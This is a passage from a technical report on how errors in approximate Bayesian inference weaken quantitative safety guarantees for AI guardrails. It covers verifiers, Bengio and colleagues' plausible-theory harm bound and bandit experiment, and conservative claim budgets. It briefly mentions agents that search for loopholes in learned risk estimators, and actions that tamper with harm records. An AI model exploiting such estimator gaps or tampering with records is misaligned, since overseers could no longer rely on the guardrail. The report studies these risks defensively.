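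Rainforth and colleagues therefore use one proposal for the numerator and another for the denominator. If each proposal is exactly proportional to its integrand, a single draw from each gives the exact answer. In general, the estimate of each integral is unbiased, but the ratio of the two estimates is biased.

For example, let the posterior be N(0,1) with a known normalising constant, and let harm mean θ > 4.75, which has probability 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The numerator's proposal is 4.75 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/4.75. An estimate from one draw then has a relative standard error of 8%, while plain sampling needs 10⁸ draws to reach 10%. The harm probability is the expected value of the weights, and no weight can exceed 1.06 × 10⁻⁶, so this limit is a certified upper bound that needs no draws.

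In the threshold experiment, Rainforth and colleagues trained a second network for the numerator, using only examples from beyond the threshold. With one unknown, the pair of networks needed about a thousand times fewer draws than the best possible self-normalised estimate. With five unknowns, the pair did better than the ordinary network but not better than that theoretical best. Rainforth and colleagues also warn that separate proposals can do worse than shared draws when the event is common, because errors in the numerator and denominator no longer cancel.

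*Expectation Programming* (2021) builds the method into Turing, a probabilistic programming system, so users don't have to derive the integrals. *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration* (2025) estimates the integrals through a series of intermediate distributions, which helps when no good proposal is available. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) derives optimal proposals for several posteriors at once, which analysts need when they check how much the answer depends on the prior.

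The numerator's proposal must still cover every part of the event. In the two-mode example, a proposal of 9 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/9 would suit the tail of N(0,1). But few of 1,000 draws would get past 9.8, so the estimated harm probability would typically be around 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times too low. The weights rise steeply toward 12, so k-hat would give a warning. As in ordinary importance sampling, it would give none if the proposal never reached a second harmful region.

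## Writing a safety claim that rests on uncertified inference

Some researchers want an AI system to act only when a program has shown that the action is unlikely to cause harm. Such a program usually gets the probability of harm from approximate inference, so an error in the inference becomes an error in the safety claim.

### Where inference enters guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and it must cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification according to the world model.

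Suppose an AI controller decides whether to run the machine part from the two-mode example. The world model is the posterior for the peak load θ, the specification requires that the probability of θ exceeding 9 be at most 10⁻³, and the verifier is the program that computes this probability.

All three components can involve inference. Where engineers can't write a world model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues propose learning a distribution over theories from data. They acknowledge that exact Bayesian induction is usually intractable and suggest approximating it, either by training a neural network to sample theories from their posterior or by using sequential Monte Carlo to refine theories, written as probabilistic programs, as data arrive. The specification can be uncertain too, because data about human preferences usually fit more than one reading of a word like "harm". The verifier then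 has to average over theories and readings, or find the worst case among them.

The verifier's guarantee can be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or an asymptotic guarantee, such as an estimated upper bound on harm that converges as computation grows. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to check. Probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit is at level 6, methods with a convergence bound for finite runs are at level 8, and sound bounds on the probability of failure are at level 9. They write that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, so a system can meet their definition without a strong guarantee.

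### What an asymptotic guarantee offers

One can reasonably argue for accepting asymptotic guarantees. For a system that deals with people or markets, it may be impossible to prove that it is safe, or even to define harm formally. A convergent method eventually becomes more accurate with more computation, and the user can keep training the network or adding particles while the system runs. Outsiders can also dispute the assumptions of an explicit world model. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people could inspect theories written in readable form, which would reduce the risk from too little training or sampling.

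The objection is that a guarantee about the limit does not bound the error of a finite run. If the controller's verifier is the sequential Monte Carlo run from N(0,1) described earlier, it almost certainly returns 0 despite its convergence theorem. The controller then runs the part, although the true harm probability is ten times the permitted maximum.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a user could estimate a network's error by sampling, but samples drawn from the network itself would have the same gap. For trained networks, they write only that they expect convergence as size or training time grows, but training can settle on a poor solution that more steps don't improve.

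Their formal definition comes close to fixing this, but it only requires the verifier to compute or estimate the probability. The verifier may be an algorithm that never stops and keeps returning sets of possible values, each more accurate than the last. (As printed, the condition makes the sets grow over time, apparently because an inclusion sign is reversed.) If every set had to contain the true value, the latest one would be a certificate whenever the verifier was stopped. For the controller, the set could start as the interval from 0 to 1, shrink to 0–0.101 once the analyst has worked through the sound case, and end at 0.00999 after the faulty case.

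### The Bayesian harm bound

Averaging over theories can also hide a danger that only a minority of them imply. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

The setup starts with a finite or countable list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for the observations and a probability of harm for every possible action. The true theory τ* must be on the list with a prior probability P(τ*) above zero. The observations may depend on one another and on the agent's earlier actions.

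The proof first shows that the posterior weight of the true theory is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by P_τ*(z)/P̄(z), where P̄(z) is the probability of z averaged over all theories with their current weights. One divided by the weight is therefore multiplied by P̄(z)/P_τ*(z). If z follows the true theory, the average of this factor is at most

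$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\frac{\bar P(z)}{P_{\tau^*}(z)}\le 1 .$$

One divided by the true theory's weight does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with this property has probability at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. Taking k = 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ·P(τ*), where P(τ*) is its starting weight.

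The user now picks a cut-off α below δ·P(τ*) and calls a theory plausible if its posterior weight is at least α. With probability at least 1−δ, the true theory is always in the plausible set, so for every action x and at every time

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau:\,P(\tau\mid D)\ge\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau).$$

Here D is the data so far. Bengio and colleagues keep a slightly larger set of theories than the plain cut-off does. They rank the theories by weight and keep a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Their proof shows that the plain cut-off is enough.

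If the true theory has prior probability 0.01 and the user accepts δ = 0.01, α must be below 10⁻⁴, and up to 10,000 theories can be plausible. The user doesn't know which theory is true, so they must assume a lower limit on its prior.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. The bound holds only after some number of observations that the theorem doesn't specify, so it is another asymptotic guarantee.

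### The bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten arms and receives a random reward. Each arm has ten features that are 0 or 1, and a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its counted features that equal 1, and each reward has N(0,1) noise added. If a reward exceeds the best arm's average, the bandit explodes and the game ends, so picking the best arm causes an explosion half the time. The theories are the 1,024 possible hidden vectors, all equally likely at first.

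A guardrail blocks any arm whose computed harm probability exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues compared guardrails over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps. With a small limit, the agent never died under the guardrail that averaged over theories or the one that knew the true vector. With α near 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died early. With α near 0, it blocked almost every arm, so deaths and rewards were both low. In between, it did about as well as the guardrail that averaged over theories.

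The theorem guarantees little for those in-between values. Each vector has prior probability 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any α above that. A 95% guarantee needs α below 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, close to the end of the range where the guardrail blocked nearly everything. For large α, the guardrail usually understated the risk of the most dangerous arm. A computer can update 1,024 weights exactly, so the experiment gives no evidence about the effect of inference errors.

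### When the sampler misses a theory

Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. A small example shows why. Three theories have posterior weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.05. An action is harmless under the first two theories but causes harm with probability 0.9 under the third.

| | Exact posterior | Sampler that misses the third theory |
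|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| Plausible theories | All three | The first two |
| Average harm probability | 0.09 | 0 |
| Harm bound | 0.9 | 0 |

The sampler's total variation error is 0.1, so its average harm probability is off by at most 0.1. The harm bound is off by 0.9 because it depends on which theories are on the list, not on their weights. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁴, even a sampler accurate to 0.01 could omit any one theory with a weight between 10⁻⁴ and 0.01.

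The user can repair the bound with a proven limit e on the error of each estimated weight. A theory whose true weight is at least α then has an estimated weight of at least α − e, so keeping every theory that meets this cut-off keeps the whole plausible set. With e = 0.02, the cut-off drops to 0.03. The third theory's estimated weight would have to be at least 0.08, so it would stay on the list. A bound on total variation distance can serve as e, because it limits the error in the probability of every event, including the event that a given theory is true. If the limit e holds only with probability 1−η, the harm bound fails with probability at most δ + η.

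This repair also protects against an agent that searches for loopholes. Such an agent might discover which actions a learned risk estimator wrongly rates as safe, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. A bound on the errors in the weights holds whatever action the agent proposes.

The repair fails when e reaches α. The cut-off is then zero, so every theory qualifies, including those the sampler never found. If the list of theories is long, almost any action will be harmful under at least one of them, and the guardrail would block almost everything. In the example, the error on the third weight is 0.1, which is twice α, so any valid e is too large for the repair to work.

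If the user can compute prior times likelihood for each theory found, an upper bound w on the total weight of the missing theories is enough. Leaving out theories makes the normalising constant too small, so the computed weights of the theories found are never too small, and the cut-off α doesn't need to be lowered for them. Each missing theory has weight at most w, so if w is below α, no plausible theory is missing.

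With exact independent draws, it would be easy to find every theory with weight α or more. There are at most 1/α such theories, and n draws miss a given one with probability at most e^(−αn). For α = 10⁻⁴, about 230,000 draws are enough to find them all with a failure probability of at most one in a million. If the sampler has total variation error d, each of these theories still appears with probability at least α − d per draw, so the number of draws needed for the same guarantee grows by a factor of α/(α − d) and becomes infinite when d reaches α.

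Averaging the harm probability over theories gives a weaker bound that still holds when inference errors are larger. The true theory's weight times its harm probability can't exceed this average, so dividing an upper limit on the average by δ·P(τ*) bounds the harm probability under the true theory. With δ·P(τ*) = 10⁻⁴, an average of at most 10⁻⁶ gives a bound of 0.01. A bound of 10⁻⁶ would require proving that the average is at most 10⁻¹⁰.

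### Building a conservative claim

For most models the analyst can't list the theories, and the claim concerns the posterior average. A conservative claim then takes five steps.

1. Find an upper limit p on the harm probability within the region that the sampler explored, by adding the sampling error and any proven inference error to the estimate.
2. Find an upper limit w on the posterior probability of everything outside that region.
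3. Treat all the missed probability as harm, which gives y = (1−w)p + w.
4. Add the doubt x that the limits in the first two steps are wrong.
5. Compare the result with the required limit. If it is too high, look for evidence that doesn't come from the sampler, or weaken the claim.

For the controller, a sampler stuck near 0 gives a tiny p that shrinks with every draw. Until someone works through the faulty case, the best available w is 0.101, so the claim stays at 0.101 however long the sampler runs. Without a proven w, the third step gives 1, and the run supports no unconditional claim about harm.

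For the fourth step, the analyst can use a result about software reliability by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. An expert has confidence 1−x that a system's probability of failure is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts probability 1−x on a failure probability of exactly y, and probability x on a system that always fails. The overall probability of failure is then at most

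$$(1-x)\,y+x=x+y-xy .$$

This formula has the same form as the third step, but x is a doubt about the argument, whereas w is a probability under the posterior. The claimed probability can never be smaller than the doubt. For example, a claim of 10⁻³ could come from 99.91% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues begin with an informal argument that 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵ justifies treating 10⁻³ as certain, but their formula gives about 0.01 in that case, which is ten times larger than 10⁻³.

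The doubt should include errors in proofs, bugs in the sampler and rounding errors. A cautious analyst also counts the failure probability of any statistical bound. The usual upper limit of 3/n after n draws without harm holds with 95% confidence, so on its own it can't support a claim below 0.05. An illustrative budget for a claim of 10⁻³ follows.

| Source of error | Allowance | What would support it |
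|---|---|---|
| Harm in the explored region | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | About 46,100 independent draws without harm |
| Failure probability of that sampling bound | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | The same draws |
| Distance between the draws and the posterior in that region | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | A proven mixing bound |
| Missed posterior probability | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | A limit on prior times likelihood elsewhere |
| Doubt about the proofs and the code | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.96% confidence in both |

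The last row is probably the hardest to justify. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong a safety assessment made before operation can be. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

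A system that takes many actions needs a bound on their total risk. If each action causes harm with probability at most y, the bound over m actions is x + m·y. The probability of a mistake in the proof, x, is added only once because all the actions rely on the same proof. For y = 10⁻⁶, x = 10⁻⁴ and a thousand actions, the bound is 0.0011. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related calculation for a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. A system proved safe under that model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. For ε = 10⁻⁶, this lower bound is 99% after 10,000 steps and 37% after a million.

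### Evidence that doesn't come from the sampler

A record of successful operation can reduce the doubt, because it doesn't depend on the sampler. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 0.0005. With no other evidence, the expert can claim only that the failure probability is at most 0.0105, because in the worst case the remaining 1% of belief falls on a system that always fails. One success rules out that case, and 50 successes lower the claim to 0.00057. However long the record, the claim never falls below 0.0005 unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is one half, 1,000 successes lower the claim to 0.00019.

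These figures assume that the tests represent real use and that testers recognise every failure. If both hold, 4,602 successes alone give 99% confidence in a failure probability below 10⁻³. Such a record also tests the world model, which no check on the sampler can do. But for a catastrophic harm, nobody can collect such a record by letting the system run.

A second computation counts as independent evidence only if it would fail for different reasons. If two samplers each miss the far mode with probability 0.1 and their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.01, but that probability can still be 0.1 if both start from the same optimizer's output. Checks that use the model's formula directly are stronger candidates for independent evidence. Examples are a bound on the likelihood in the unexplored region and, where computationally feasible, sound interval bounds for probabilistic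 programs.

If the analyst can't find enough evidence for a claim, the analyst has to weaken it. The designers of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain originally required that its software-based protection system fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware system. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive operational testing later supported it with high confidence.

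An analyst who can't bound the missed probability can make similar changes. The claim can be conditional, for example by giving the probability of harm if θ is below 6, and a sensor or mechanical stop can handle cases where θ is 6 or more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period leaves fewer future effects to verify, but it doesn't make a missed posterior mode easier to find.

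### If the true theory is not on the list

Even with exact inference, the harm bound would depend on the true theory being among the candidates, an assumption called realizability. Bengio and colleagues show how the bound can fail without it, using a fair coin and only two theories, which give heads probability p and 1−p. If p = 0.9, each toss multiplies the odds between the theories by 9 or 1/9. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, so the odds are in the billions for one wrong theory, and the favored theory keeps changing over time. If heads means harm and the currently favored theory gives heads probability 0.1, the bound is 0.1, but the true probability is 0.5.

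The list also has to be countable. If a theory contains a continuous parameter, each value usually has prior probability zero, so δ·P(τ*) is zero and no positive cut-off works. Rounding the parameter to a grid gives each grid value a positive prior, but the list will usually omit the true value because it lies between grid points. The essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* treats realizability and countability as the frontier of this line of work rather than as a reason to dismiss it.

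Data can also fail to separate two theories that are both on the list. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which a variable means that harm occurred with one in which it means that someone recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories assign every observation the same probability, so their relative weights never change. For a small enough α, the plausible set will very probably contain both, and a guardrail could then block actions that tamper with the records. An approximation that keeps only one of several equally good explanations could lose this protection.

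### What LawZero and ARIA have proposed since

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is a safety case for a design called Scientist AI, published by LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. The design uses a network trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in natural language. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that giving it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, which would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few networks do this before training, and that training never rewards a network for the consequences of its answers.

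The work announced in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) defines safety relative to the Bayesian posterior and acknowledges that limited computation makes the network's approximation imperfect. Its scope excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computation. In the announcement, LawZero likewise calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee.

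Most of the inference errors in this report are unintentional, but they can still be correlated. A network that has missed one theory understates the harm in every question where that theory matters. For example, if it returns N(0,1) for every part with a clean inspection, it approves them all. Scientist AI can also average its predictions over explanations that a second network proposes. If that network never proposes a hidden fault, the average leaves the fault out, just as importance sampling does when no draw reaches the far mode.

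The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the current goal as quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety for code, control systems and models that AI produces. The programme shifted its focus toward tools and cybersecurity in a May 2026 update.

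Part of the programme develops languages for representing different sources of uncertainty, so that ARIA can "soundly over approximate" an application. A sound over-approximation includes every behavior the real system could show, so its error can only overstate the risk. For the controller, it would have to include the faulty case even if no sampler had found it, although the resulting bound might be too wide to use. Software already has an exact mathematical description, so a proof about it may need no posterior over theories. Energy grids and clinical trials, which ARIA also lists as possible demonstrations, depend on quantities that must be inferred from data.
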